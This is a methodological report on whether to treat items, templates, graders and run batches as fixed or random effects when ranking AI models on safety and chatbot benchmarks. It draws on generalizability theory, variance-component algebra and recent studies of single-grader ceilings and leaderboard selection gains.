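# Random or fixed: how to model batch, prompt and grader effects when ranking AI models on benchmarks

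## What a benchmark score depends on, and what fixed and random effects are

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks on which developers and outside evaluators compare AI models. Safety benchmarks contain requests that a model ought to refuse or handle with care, and models are commonly ranked by the share of their responses that a grader marks as unsafe. That share depends on the model, but also on which requests the benchmark contains, how they are worded, who or what grades the responses, and the day and machines on which the models ran. Statisticians usually treat such influences either as fixed features of the test or as random draws from a larger population. Which treatment suits AI benchmarks is disputed, and the choice affects how far a ranking can be generalized beyond the original test.

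AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 hazard categories, including hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, took 36 of its demonstration requests, collected responses from four models and had a panel of three language models grade them. About 94% of the responses were safe. Most of the variation in the grades came from the other 6%, which were borderline cases where the graders disagreed about whether a refusal was adequate. The unsafe share in this sample therefore depends largely on responses the graders disagreed about.

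A model's benchmark score, such as 6% unsafe, depends on the model, the conditions of the evaluation and chance. Conditions are anything about the evaluation, other than the tested model, that can change the score. They include the items, template, grader and batch. The items are the individual test questions or tasks. The template is the wording and format around an item, such as an instruction to think step by step. For an agent, which is a model that uses tools over many steps, the template also includes the harness, meaning the system prompt, the tools and the software loop that runs the model. The grader is the human, program or language model that scores a response, together with its rubric and settings; many papers call it the judge. A batch is a group of runs that share a date, a serving provider, a software version and resource limits. Chance affects the score because a language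 model usually generates text by sampling from a probability distribution, so the same item in the same template can produce a refusal on one run and compliance on the next.

Writers use the word "prompt" to mean either an item or a template. In Messing's paper, the 36 AILuminate "prompts" are items, while a "prompt variant" is a template. Each of his 141 statistical "items", however, is a request paired with one model's response to it. An evaluator can swap the items to learn whether a result holds for other dangerous requests, or swap the template to learn whether it holds for the same requests in other words. A prompt set is the items together with the templates around them.

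### The score as a sum

The usual statistical model writes each graded response as a sum of contributions:

$$y = \mu + M_m + I_i + T_t + G_g + B_b + (MI)_{mi} + (MT)_{mt} + (MG)_{mg} + (MB)_{mb} + e$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the grader marked the response unsafe and 0 if not, and a model's score is the average of its $y$ values. The subscripts identify the response's model $m$, item $i$, template $t$, grader $g$ and batch $b$. The overall average is $\mu$, and $M_m$ is how far model $m$ is above or below it, so a positive $M_m$ means more unsafe responses than average.

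The next four terms are the main effects of the conditions. If $G_g$ is 0.03, grader $g$ marks three percentage points more responses unsafe than the average grader does, whichever model wrote them.

The terms in brackets are model-by-condition interactions. Each is a single quantity, not a product, and is the part of a condition's effect that differs between models. $(MG)_{mg}$ is the extra strictness or leniency of grader $g$ towards model $m$ in particular. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives an example of a model-by-item interaction, in which a model that has memorised a specific question does better on it than you would expect from its general ability and the question's difficulty.

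The residual noise $e$ contains sampling randomness and everything else not included in the equation. A fuller version would add interactions between two conditions, such as a grader who is strict about medical items no matter which model answered. Those terms are the same for every model, so for ranking they behave like main effects. Because $y$ can only be 0 or 1, many analysts prefer a logistic version, which adds the same kinds of effect on the log-odds scale.

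Messing's equation has the same structure. It includes a term for temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of words is, and a single "model" term that represents the tested model in one application and the grader in another.

Whether an analyst can separate these terms depends on the data. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that an evaluation with one sampled response per prompt mixes the effect of the prompt with random variation between responses, and so may overstate how much wording matters. Similarly, *DEPART* (2026), an analysis of 7 models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages, has only one observation for each combination of model, benchmark and language. Its statistical model leaves out the three-way interaction because separating it from $e$ would require repeated runs of the same combination.

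Each set of effects has a variance, called a variance component, which is the part of the variance in scores that comes from that source. The graders' main effects have variance $\sigma_G^2$, the model-by-grader interactions have variance $\sigma_{MG}^2$, and so on. With only models, items and graders, the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter lists seven components: one for each of the three, one for each pair and one for all three together. The square root of a component is easier to interpret. If $\sigma_G$ is 0.02, a grader's average score typically differs from the average across graders by about two percentage points.

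A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if we repeated the procedure that produced it. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, often about two standard errors on either side, from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. Both definitions depend on repeating the evaluation, but neither specifies what would stay the same and what would change.

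### What "fixed" and "random" mean

A condition's effect is fixed if the condition would stay the same when someone repeated the evaluation, and random if the repetition would draw new levels of it, such as other graders from the pool of possible graders. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) makes much the same distinction for psychology experiments. Fixed effects are constant from one experiment to the next, whereas a second run of the experiment would recruit different participants and so produce different participant effects.

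What a repetition of the benchmark would redraw affects the standard error even when the score stays the same. For example, a model might give unsafe responses to 6% of 1,000 randomly drawn items, all marked by one grader. If a repetition would draw new items but keep the grader, the standard error is about 0.75 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from roughly 4.5% to 7.5%. If it would also draw a new grader, and earlier work put the standard deviation among graders at two points, the standard error rises to about 2.1 points and the interval runs from about 1.8% to 10.2%. Both intervals are correct, but they are for different estimands, the exact quantities that an analysis is meant to estimate. The first interval is for the unsafe share according to this grader, and the second is for the unsafe share according to graders of this kind.

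An evaluator decides whether to treat each condition as fixed or random, and most analyses include both kinds of effect, hence the name "mixed-effects model". Messing treats items and templates as random because he wants a result that also holds for other items and templates that might have been drawn. He treats temperature as fixed because he regards it as something like a dose. He also treats graders as fixed, because people choose them on purpose and do not usually want to generalise to a population of graders.

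Statisticians do not agree on the vocabulary. Gelman (2005), in *Analysis of variance*, a paper on the classical technique for dividing the variation in a dataset among its sources, lists five definitions that he had found in use and calls them incompatible:

1. An effect is fixed if it is constant across individuals and random if it varies between them.
2. It is fixed if the researcher cares about these particular levels, and random if the interest lies in the population behind them.
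3. It is fixed if the levels in the study exhaust the population, and random if they are a negligible part of it.
4. It is random if the analyst assumes that it is the realised value of a random variable.
5. It is fixed if the analyst estimates it by least squares or maximum likelihood, and random if the analyst estimates it with shrinkage, which pulls noisy estimates towards the group mean.

These tests can disagree. Suppose an evaluator deliberately picks three graders, cares only about those three, and fits the data with software that shrinks the grader effects. The graders are fixed by the test of interest but random by the test of estimation method, and also by the population test, because they are a small part of all possible graders. The same confusion appears in Messing's analysis, which labels graders fixed but uses a confidence interval that allows for variation among new graders.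 He reports that this makes the interval too wide for a fixed panel, with a nominal 95% interval covering the true value 99 to 100% of the time.

Gelman proposes dropping the words "fixed" and "random". He would call coefficients "constant" or "varying" and model every batch of effects as draws from a distribution, where a "batch" is a family of related coefficients, not a batch of runs. The old distinction would then apply to how people use the results. His example is a set of five medical treatments that everyone believes to be the only ones in existence, until someone discovers that they belong to a larger family, which he calls the superpopulation. On his approach, the estimates for the five stay the same, but the superpopulation's variance becomes useful because it describes how far a sixth treatment might lie from the rest. In his *Rejoinder to "Analysis of variance"*, he also denies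 that "random effect" has any clear definition.

One *Discussion of "Analysis of variance"* questions whether it is always wise to avoid the terms "fixed" and "random", since choosing between them forces the analyst to know the study's design and decide how to view the treatments. Another *Discussion of "Analysis of variance"* objects that Gelman takes exchangeability for granted, and holds that a random-effects model of this sort makes sense only in very special circumstances. Effects are exchangeable when nothing known in advance distinguishes one level from another. The objection has some force for AI graders. If one grader on a panel comes from the company that built one of the tested models, an evaluator has a reason, before seeing any data, to expect that grader to behave differently from the others.

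Most of these objections don't apply to the repetition question. It is close to the definition on Gelman's list that is based on interest, it does not depend on the software, and it requires the evaluator to state what the ranking is supposed to hold for. The rest of this report uses "fixed" and "random" in the sense given by that question.

### When a condition can change the order

A ranking depends on the differences between models' scores, and many influences on a score cancel when one score is subtracted from another. Suppose two graders each mark two models' responses to the same long list of items. The entries are invented percentages of unsafe responses.

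| | Grader P | Grader Q |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10 | 16 |
| Model 2 | 14 | 20 |

Grader Q is six points stricter with both models. Model 1 is four points safer whichever grader is used. In the notation above, the grader has a main effect and all the interactions are zero.

Now let grader Q be stricter with model 1 only:

| | Grader P | Grader Q |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Model 2 | 14 | 14 |

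Model 1 is the safer model by four points under grader P, but the less safe by six under grader Q. The interaction between model and grader causes this reversal. Grader Q also has a positive main effect, since it marks 17% of responses unsafe on average against 12% for grader P, but that effect does not change the order.

The general result takes one line of algebra. A crossed design is one in which every model meets every condition: the same items, in the same templates, before the same graders, in the same batches. Average the equation over all of those for each model and subtract:

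$$\bar y_1 - \bar y_2 = (M_1 - M_2) + (\overline{MI}_1 - \overline{MI}_2) + (\overline{MT}_1 - \overline{MT}_2) + (\overline{MG}_1 - \overline{MG}_2) + (\overline{MB}_1 - \overline{MB}_2) + (\bar e_1 - \bar e_2)$$

The terms $I$, $T$, $G$ and $B$ cancel because both averages contain the same ones. So in a crossed design, the main effects of conditions don't change the difference between models, and the only condition effects that can alter a ranking are interactions. An interaction may be too small to do so. If grader Q had been stricter with model 1 by two points instead of ten, model 1 would have kept its lead. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends comparing models item by item and not only by their totals, since pairing likewise removes the difficulty of each question from the comparison.

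Two limits on this result matter for safety work. First, it applies to differences between models, not to the level of any one model's score. If a developer has promised to release a model only when its unsafe share is below 15%, model 1 in the first table passes under grader P and fails under grader Q, because the grader's effect doesn't cancel. Second, the result requires a crossed design, in which every grader marks every model. If grader Q had marked only model 1 and grader P only model 2, the first table would have shown 16% for model 1 and 14% for model 2, which is the wrong order. Unequal testing of this kind lets main effects change the ranking even when there is no interaction.

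The second table also shows why the choice between fixed and random matters. Averaged over both graders, model 1 has 15% unsafe responses and model 2 has 14%. If the two graders are fixed, model 2 is safer by one point for this panel, and the only remaining uncertainty comes from items and chance. If they are random, the evidence about graders in general consists of two differences, four points one way and six the other. Their average has a standard error of five points. With just two graders to estimate the spread from, the usual 95% interval extends more than 60 points in both directions, so the table doesn't establish which model graders in general would rate safer. Gelman makes the general point that a researcher with plenty of data on two levels of a factor can learn a lot about those two but very little about any others. For the same reason, the first table is weak evidence that a third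 grader would also put the gap at four points.

In a crossed design with $n$ randomly drawn graders, the graders add $2\sigma_{MG}^2/n$ to the variance of the difference between two models, assuming that the interactions are independent across models. This contribution shrinks as graders are added, and it does not include $\sigma_G^2$, the variance of average differences between graders. Published variance shares are therefore easy to misread. In Messing's AILuminate analysis, average differences between graders account for the largest share of the variance in the mean safety rating, 43.8%, but they would cancel from a crossed comparison of the four models. Messing counts each pair of request and response as an item, so any tendency of a grader to be harder on one model is part of the item-by-grader share, which is 16.7% and also includes other effects.

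Whether a given condition works mainly through its main effect or through interactions is an empirical question. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter simulates repeated evaluations of ten models and finds that changes of prompt and item largely cancel across models on a long, fixed benchmark, while disagreement among raters does not. But the simulation represents a change of prompt as a change in item difficulty that all models share, which was bound to cancel. Real conditions can affect systems differently. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) ran nine document-retrieval systems on 30 datasets. On a dataset of duplicate questions from Quora, Qwen3 scored 89.0 and ReasonEmbed 48.5. On a set of biology questions that demand more reasoning, Qwen3 scored 19.7 and ReasonEmbed 53.2. These are retrieval scores, not safety scores, but the gap between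 the two systems changed by more than 70 points from one dataset to the other, which is a clear interaction.

An analysis can therefore treat its graders or items as random and still make a ranking look more certain than it is. This happens if it includes only their main effects as random, because it then omits the variation that doesn't cancel when models are compared. Barr and colleagues studied the equivalent mistake in psychology, where researchers let participants differ in their overall response times but not in their response to the treatment. In their simulations, such analyses could report nonexistent effects at rates they call catastrophically high.

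### Origins in psychology and educational testing

In 1973, Herbert Clark described this problem in psychology and called it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Researchers tested a few words, treated them as fixed, and drew conclusions about the whole language. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024), which applies his argument to claims about what OpenAI's GPT-4 can do, retells a thought experiment that Clark took from an earlier paper by Coleman. One experimenter draws some nouns and some verbs at random, tests participants on them, and finds a reliably larger response to the nouns. Another experimenter draws different nouns and verbs and finds the reverse, just as reliably. Each has good evidence about the words they tested, but not about nouns and verbs in general.

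The remedy was to treat both words and participants as random. Clark proposed test statistics that did so, but according to Barr and colleagues, the field settled on a weaker convention of accepting a result if it passed two tests, one that treated only participants as random and one that treated only words as random. In Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, either test used alone could, in extreme cases, produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate.

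Benchmarks have an advantage over Clark's case because every model can face the same items, so the items' main effects cancel when models are compared. In Clark's case, each word is either a noun or a verb, so the peculiarities of the chosen words directly affect the comparison. In a ranking of models on the same items, the fallacy applies only to the model-by-item interaction. The items' main effects still matter for a claim about a single model's level of ability.

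Educational testing arrived at the same ideas through work on measurement. *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (Cronbach, Gleser and colleagues, 1972) gave the full statement of generalizability theory, which was developed mainly in the 1960s, according to *Generalizability Theory References* (Brennan and Liao, 2020). Older test theory put all error into a single term, whereas generalizability theory divides it among its sources, called facets, such as the items on an examination, the raters who mark it and the occasion on which students sit it. The theory treats the test a student took as a sample from a universe of tests that the examiner would have accepted in its place, and a score is dependable to the extent that it generalises from that sample to the universe. An examiner can use the variance components to project how precision would change with more raters or more items.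 The theory also separates decisions that depend on the order of the candidates from decisions that depend on a pass mark, because a rater who is equally strict with everyone does not change the order but can still cause a candidate to fail.

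## The case for random effects: a ranking should hold for other prompts, graders and runs

The argument for random effects starts from how people use rankings. A hospital choosing between two chatbots wants to know which one is safer, and cares little which one looked safer to a particular grader on a particular day. Stanford AIMS Lab argues that evaluators in general want to know how a model would do across all the items, judges and occasions they might have used, and rarely care how it did on "these particular items, graded by this judge, on this day". In a passage on behavioural measurement that Shavelson and Webb (1981) quote in *Generalizability Theory*, Cronbach and colleagues likewise say that a decision maker is "almost never interested" in the particular questions, tester or moment.

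If a benchmark could have used other prompts, graders or runs equally well, its published scores depend partly on chance, and the reported uncertainty should include that variation. Benchmark operators do replace their graders. Messing notes that version 1.0 of AILuminate used a panel of graders, while versions since 1.2 use a single evaluator that MLCommons trained itself. Anyone who still relied on a version 1.0 ranking after that change was assuming that the order would stay the same under a new grader.

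Published intervals usually leave this luck out. Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and found none that separated out the variance due to templates, temperature or interactions. SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, and Tau-bench, a benchmark for agents, report scores without intervals. MLE-bench and PaperBench, which test AI research skills, report a standard error from repeated runs on the same tasks. OpenAI uses a similar method in its system cards and warns that it "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". Such intervals treat the items, template and grader as fixed and include only the chance variation between runs.

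### G-studies and D-studies

Generalizability theory provides a way to estimate how much results depend on which prompts, graders and runs happened to be sampled. In a generalizability study, or G-study, the evaluator runs a crossed pilot and estimates a variance component for each condition and interaction. In a decision study, or D-study, she then uses those components to project the error of a possible design, such as 500 items with three graders, before paying for it.

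An evaluator first has to say which graders, items and templates she would accept. *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2025), a teaching text first printed in 1992, describes an imaginary investigator designing a writing test. She might accept any college instructor with a doctorate in English as a rater, while a colleague might want high school teachers and so may have little interest in her results. Someone ranking AI models has a similar choice between, say, current language models and trained human annotators as graders, and a ranking that holds across language-model graders may not hold across human ones.

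The evaluator uses the pilot to isolate the model-by-grader interaction roughly as follows. Suppose three graders mark four models' responses to the same items. For each pairing of model and grader, she takes the average score and subtracts what the model's overall average and the grader's overall strictness would predict. The remainder shows how much harder that grader was on that model than on the others. Some remainder would appear even if the graders treated all models alike, because the number of items is finite and grading is noisy. She estimates this chance portion from the item-level scores and subtracts it, which leaves an estimate of $\sigma_{MG}^2$.

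This calculation needs at least two graders. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 use checklists to mark short science answers whose correct marks he already knew. The model got 4.72% of the marks wrong in the 180 answers with usable output. Yet KR-20, a common reliability coefficient, was 0.522 for the model's marks and 0.523 for the correct ones. The near-match was partly a coincidence, but with one grader and one template, no reliability coefficient calculated from those marks alone can separate the grader's mistakes from the differences among answers and checklist items.

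Brennan's investigator runs a pilot in which raters score students' essays on several topics. The table below shows the components she estimates from it. The second column of numbers is her D-study for a test with three topics and two raters. She divides each component by the number of topics, raters or both that the average covers.

| Source of variance | One topic, one rater | Average of three topics and two raters | Can it change the order of students? |
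|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.25 | 0.25 | This is what the test measures |
| Topics | 0.06 | 0.02 | No |
| Raters | 0.02 | 0.01 | No |
| Student by topic | 0.15 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Student by rater | 0.04 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Topic by rater | 0.00 | 0.00 | No |
| Everything else | 0.12 | 0.02 | Yes |

The variance components that can change the order of students sum to 0.09, so the standard error of a student's standing relative to other students is 0.30. Comparing a student with a pass mark adds the differences in topic difficulty and rater strictness, which raises the error variance to 0.12 and the standard error to 0.35. Students' standing depends more on the topic than on the rater, so a fourth topic would help more than a third rater. For this test, Brennan recommends as many topics as possible and two or three raters. AI benchmarks, by contrast, often have hundreds of items and a single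 grader.

Small pilots give imprecise estimates of variance components. Cronbach and colleagues warned of this, and Shavelson and Webb call it the "Achilles heel" of generalizability theory. A pilot with four models and three graders has only six degrees of freedom for estimating the model-by-grader interaction. If the estimated standard deviation were two percentage points, the 95% interval would run from about 1.3 to 4.4 points, even with unlimited items.

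### Why more items can't replace a second grader

For a ranking, the relevant quantity is the relative error variance, which is the error in a model's score compared with the scores of other models in the same crossed evaluation. With $n_I$ items, $n_G$ graders and $n_R$ repeated runs of each grading, it is

$$\sigma_\delta^2 = \frac{\sigma_{MI}^2}{n_I} + \frac{\sigma_{MG}^2}{n_G} + \frac{\sigma_{MIG}^2}{n_I n_G} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n_I n_G n_R}$$

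The first term is the model-by-item variance divided by the number of items, and the second is the model-by-grader variance divided by the number of graders. The other two terms cover the three-way interaction and the noise between runs. The main effects of items and graders are absent because they cancel in a crossed comparison. A difference between two models has variance $2\sigma_\delta^2$, so the smallest difference that a 95% interval would distinguish from zero is $1.96\sqrt{2\sigma_\delta^2}$.

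The number of items does not appear in the model-by-grader term. If a grader marks one model two points too low on average, averaging over a million items gives a very precise score that is still two points too low. Templates and batches have the same effect, and add the terms $\sigma_{MT}^2/n_T$ and $\sigma_{MB}^2/n_B$ to a fuller version of the formula. For an evaluator who uses one template on one day, $n_T$ and $n_B$ are both one, and adding items to the benchmark reduces neither term.

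Suppose that on an invented safety benchmark, the model-by-item interaction has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points and the model-by-grader interaction has one of 2 points. With 400 items and one grader, and ignoring smaller terms, the relative error variance is $900/400 + 4/1 = 6.25$, of which the grader term contributes 4.

| Design | Relative error variance | Smallest detectable difference, in points |
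|---|---|---|
| 400 items, one grader, treated as fixed | 2.25 | 4.2 |
| 400 items, one grader, treated as random | 6.25 | 6.9 |
| 800 items, one grader, treated as random | 5.13 | 6.3 |
| 400 items, two graders, treated as random | 4.25 | 5.7 |
| Unlimited items, one grader, treated as random | 4.00 | 5.5 |

Suppose two models are six points apart. The evaluator can report a difference between them if she treats the grader as fixed, but not if she treats the grader as random. In the random case, adding a second grader would let her report a difference, while doubling the items would not, even though both require the same number of gradings. With a single grader, she would need 3,600 items to match two graders on 400 items.

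If the true difference equaled the "smallest detectable difference" of 6.9 points, an evaluation with the basic design would detect it only about half the time. The true difference would have to be about ten points for 80% of such evaluations to detect it.

Psychometricians often summarise a design with the generalizability coefficient, $\sigma_M^2/(\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_\delta^2)$, where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance of the models' true scores. It is roughly the correlation to expect between the models' scores in two such evaluations, each with its own items and graders, and 0.8 is a conventional minimum. With one grader and unlimited items, the coefficient approaches

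$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MG}^2}$$

This is the single-grader ceiling. In the invented example, it would be 0.8 if the models' true scores had a standard deviation of four points, and 0.5 if the models were closer together, with a standard deviation of two points. The smallest detectable difference would be the same in both cases. A low ceiling can therefore mean that the grader is erratic or that the models are similar.

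The same limit can arise with human interviewers. Shavelson and Webb describe a study in which two interviewers each questioned 20 survivors of a disaster and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. The survivor-by-interviewer component was 1.82, almost as large as the 1.84 for real differences among survivors. The coefficient was 0.33 with one interviewer and one rater, and 0.56 with two of each. On these figures, the coefficient with a single interviewer could not have exceeded 0.50, no matter how many raters scored the interviews.

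### Measured ceilings and published improvements

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) estimated these components for benchmarks that language models grade. The items came from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, three sets of open-ended requests that researchers use to compare chatbots. Anand also assembled a fourth set by keeping the items on which systems differed most. The main panel of 42 systems consisted of 14 models, each under three prompt configurations. Nine graders each scored every response three times from 0 to 5, giving about 350,000 judgments. At first, the software that relayed requests to the graders returned stored copies of earlier answers for 99.8% of the repeat requests, which made the graders look perfectly consistent.

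The table gives results for all nine graders. The detectable differences assume 30 items, one grader and one run. The last column is the number of graders needed for a coefficient of 0.8 with 30 items and three runs.

| Item set | Smallest detectable difference (0–5 scale) | Single-grader ceiling | Graders needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.63 | 0.600 | 25 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.58 | 0.706 | 7 |
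| Anand's screened set | 1.24 | 0.746 | 2 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.71 | 0.792 | 2 |

On these estimates, no item set reaches 0.8 with one grader, although Arena-Hard's estimate is uncertain enough that its true ceiling may well be above 0.8. The ceilings also depend on which graders the evaluator would accept. With only the six current-generation graders, which Anand treats as the primary panel, three of the four sets pass 0.8 and MT-Bench comes to 0.798.

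Anand compared the detectable differences with the margins a careful researcher would usually calculate by resampling only the items. Those margins were 0.34 to 0.49 points, too small by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.8. Neighbouring systems in the top ten were only about 0.01 points apart. A single grader would put such a pair in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, and three graders would do little better.

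In the same study, differences between prompt configurations of the same model accounted for 55.7% of the variance among the 42 systems on MT-Bench. When Anand counted configuration as a source of error, the ceiling on how well the benchmark separates models fell from 0.600 to 0.404 on MT-Bench and from 0.706 to 0.567 on AlpacaEval 2. On the screened set, though, configurations accounted for none of the variance, so the importance of templates seems to depend heavily on the items.

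To see whether this level of error matters in practice, Anand collected the headline improvements from papers that compare systems with a language-model grader. Anand could convert 60 of them to a 0–5 scale, and their median was 0.28 points. With one grader and each benchmark's usual number of items, the smallest detectable difference was between 0.41 and 1.24 points. Most of the 60 improvements came from other benchmarks, so the best comparison is with the 17 from MT-Bench. Their median was 0.17 points, and all 17 were below 0.54 points, the smallest detectable difference for MT-Bench at its usual 80 items.

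The 17 improvements may still be real. A single grader can't establish a difference below the threshold for graders in general, but many of these papers may have been intended to show only that a method does better according to the usual grader. Anand's threshold is also probably too high for them. It comes from the nine-grader panel, which includes a deliberately weak grader, and from a generic rubric that separates systems somewhat less well than MT-Bench's own grading instructions. The formula also treats the two systems as independent draws, but papers often compare two versions of one model. A grader that is harsh on one version is probably harsh on the other, so part of the interaction cancels.

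Anand checked for false positives by comparing two sets of responses from the same system. The most common protocol found a difference in 2.5% of cases, below the intended rate. But a grader has the same bias towards both sets, so the bias cancels, and the check has little bearing on comparisons between different systems.

The judgments are available only on request, which makes the estimates harder to check. But the algebra behind the ceiling doesn't depend on those judgments, so an evaluator who doubts Anand's estimate of $\sigma_{MG}^2$ can run a pilot and put her own estimate into the formula.

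Anand also used the components for a D-study of the kind Brennan describes. On MT-Bench, the best design for a budget of 120 gradings per system had 30 items, four graders and one run, and the best for 1,080 gradings had 108 items, ten graders and one run. At every budget he examined, adding a new item or a new grader was better than repeating a grading with the same grader.

### How independent the graders are

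Dividing $\sigma_{MG}^2$ by the number of graders assumes that their biases towards particular models are unrelated. A second copy of the same grader would add no information, but the formula would still count it as another grader. Anand included the same grader through two different providers. The difference in how the two versions treated systems was only 1.4% to 5.0% as large as the difference between distinct current models. In a separate panel of five open-weight graders, disagreement was 2.17 times as large between model families as within them.

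A panel of graders from one company may therefore be less informative than its size suggests. In the invented example, suppose that graders from the same company share half of the model-by-grader variance. Using two graders from that company then leaves a variance of 3 instead of 2, which raises the smallest detectable difference from 5.7 points to 6.4. The six-point gap is again too small to detect.

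A bias that every acceptable grader shares is a more serious problem, because it produces no disagreement. In the equation for the score, it becomes part of the model's own effect $M_m$ and does not appear in the variance components. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, found evidence of such shared error when they had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons. The models agreed with one another more than with expert human raters. Combining them, whether by unanimous vote or by giving more weight to those with better benchmark scores, made the ratings match students' learning gains less well. Treating graders as random does not correct such an error, because the resulting interval is for the average score that graders of this type would give, and that average may be wrong.

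Anand's results on SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings, show the same limit, but milder. Going from 10 items and one grader to 50 items and nine graders raised the generalizability coefficient from 0.711 to 0.959, but raised the rank correlation with a consensus of three experts only from 0.596 to 0.710.

Using human graders instead of language models would not have removed the model-by-grader term. On SummEval, its variance was 0.07 to 0.13 times the variance among systems for language-model graders, 0.34 times for experts and 0.67 times for crowd workers. Those ratios limit the reliability of a ranking from a single grader to about 0.9, 0.75 and 0.6 respectively. SummEval is only one, rather old, summarisation task, and Anand thinks it probably makes language-model graders look better than they are. Still, the result suggests that a single human grader is no safer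 a basis for a ranking than a single language model.

### More data with one grader and one template

Messing applies generalizability theory to the whole process that produces a score, under the name "total evaluation error". His version of the D-study projects the error of an average score from the number of items, templates, graders and repeated calls. This error includes the main effects because it concerns the score itself. As the number of items grows, the error variance falls towards a floor of roughly $\sigma_T^2/n_T + \sigma_G^2/n_G$, where $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance among templates.

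Messing's clearest demonstration uses Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. He had three language models grade 4,676 of these matches, each under five templates. He then simulated a researcher who uses one grader with one template and calculates a 95% interval from the variation among matches. He took the average over all 15 combinations of grader and template as the true value. The interval captured this value reasonably often with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000.

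The extra data made the interval less trustworthy because the interval narrowed around the average for one grader and template, not the average the researcher wanted. Messing's intervals, which allow for new graders and templates, kept their coverage at 95% or above. A researcher who wanted only the average over the 15 combinations could have used all of them and resampled the matches. If the target is the average over graders and templates in general, the single-combination interval's coverage should be even lower than 78%.

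Messing also examined how developers can exploit this variation. Before the launch of Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena and published only the best result. If the variants are equally good and their scores differ only by noise, the expected gain from choosing the best is

$$E[\max(Z_1, \ldots, Z_K)] \times \sigma$$

where $K$ is the number of attempts, the $Z$s are independent standard normal draws and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. For 27 attempts the first factor is about two, so the developer gains about two standard deviations without improving the model.

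The table gives Messing's estimates in Elo points, a rating scale on which a 56-point lead means winning about 58% of the time. The typical model had 163 matches in his sample. The last column is a projection for 3,464 votes per model, the median number at launch on the live site.

| Source of the verdicts | Gain from best of 27 in the sample | Projected gain with 3,464 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 | 10 |
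| One grader, one template | 56 | 41 |
| Three graders and five templates, averaged | 32 | 7 |

Averaging over graders and templates cut the gain by 43% in the sample. The reduction is larger in the projection because more votes remove most of the noise from voters and matches but leave the noise from a single grader and template. For human voting, LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain from pre-release testing at about 11 Elo after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and adds that it shrinks to zero as fresh votes arrive. LMArena runs the site and has an interest in a low number, but Messing's figure of 10 points for 27 variants is similar. Fresh votes would not eliminate the gain on a benchmark with one language-model grader.

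The 56-point figure is for a developer who can vary the grader and template between attempts and report the highest-scoring combination. According to Messing, differences in graders' overall tendencies make up the largest part of this exploitable variation. A leaderboard that uses one grader and one template for every model removes that part. A developer could still submit many variants and keep the one this grader happens to favour, but the gain would depend on the interaction between variant and grader.

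### Levels and differences

The fall in coverage to 78% in Messing's results does not show that published rankings are too confident. His intervals are for the level of a score, so they include differences in graders' overall strictness, which don't affect a crossed ranking. His model also has no separate term for the interaction between tested model and grader, as he acknowledges. Anand makes the related criticism that Messing's analysis treats the item as the thing to be measured, so it addresses the quality of the grading more than a benchmark's ability to separate systems.

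Given this objection, Messing's evidence supports treating graders as random only when the claim is about a level, such as whether a model's unsafe share is below 15%, or when developers choose their own graders and templates. Anand's evidence is more relevant to a ranking on a crossed benchmark because it concerns differences between systems. In both analyses, extra items cannot average out the contribution of a single grader. That contribution is $\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_{MG}^2$ for the level of one model's score and $2\sigma_{MG}^2$ for the difference between two models' scores.

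The size of the main effects is not a reliable guide to the size of the interactions, or vice versa. In the study of disaster survivors, the variance was 0.49 for interviewers' overall tendencies and 1.82 for their interactions with particular survivors, so most of the variance due to interviewers would remain after the main effects cancelled. Graders that differ greatly in strictness but agree on the order of models would instead have large main effects and small interactions.

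There is less evidence for safety benchmarks. Messing had safety data but did not estimate the model-by-grader interaction, and most of Anand's items are general requests to a chatbot. An evaluator who wants to rank models by safety would need to run a crossed pilot on her own items. In the invented example, if the model-by-grader standard deviation were one point instead of two, the smallest detectable difference would fall from 6.9 to 5.0 points, and a single grader would be enough to detect the six-point gap.

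## The case for fixed effects: the benchmark and its grader are what is being reported

A leaderboard entry such as "6% unsafe on AILuminate 1.2" reports how a particular evaluator graded a model's responses to particular requests. Anyone checking the figure would use the same requests and evaluator, so by the repetition question both are fixed. According to Messing, the evaluator is deterministic, so it always gives a particular response the same grade. No other grader can produce an AILuminate 1.2 score, so the evaluator does not represent a population of graders.

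On this view, a benchmark is a measuring instrument. A nurse taking a patient's temperature does not add uncertainty to the reading to allow for every thermometer the hospital might have bought. If her thermometer reads half a degree high, that error is constant and she can find it by calibration. An evaluator can likewise check whether a grader is lenient towards one model by comparing the grader's marks with those of trained people.

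Many uses of benchmarks fit this description. A developer who runs the same internal safety benchmark on every new version of a model wants to know whether the latest change raised the unsafe share. An interval that also accounted for variation across all other graders could be too wide to reveal a real regression. A contract or regulation may also name a specific version of a benchmark, and compliance then depends on the score on that version.

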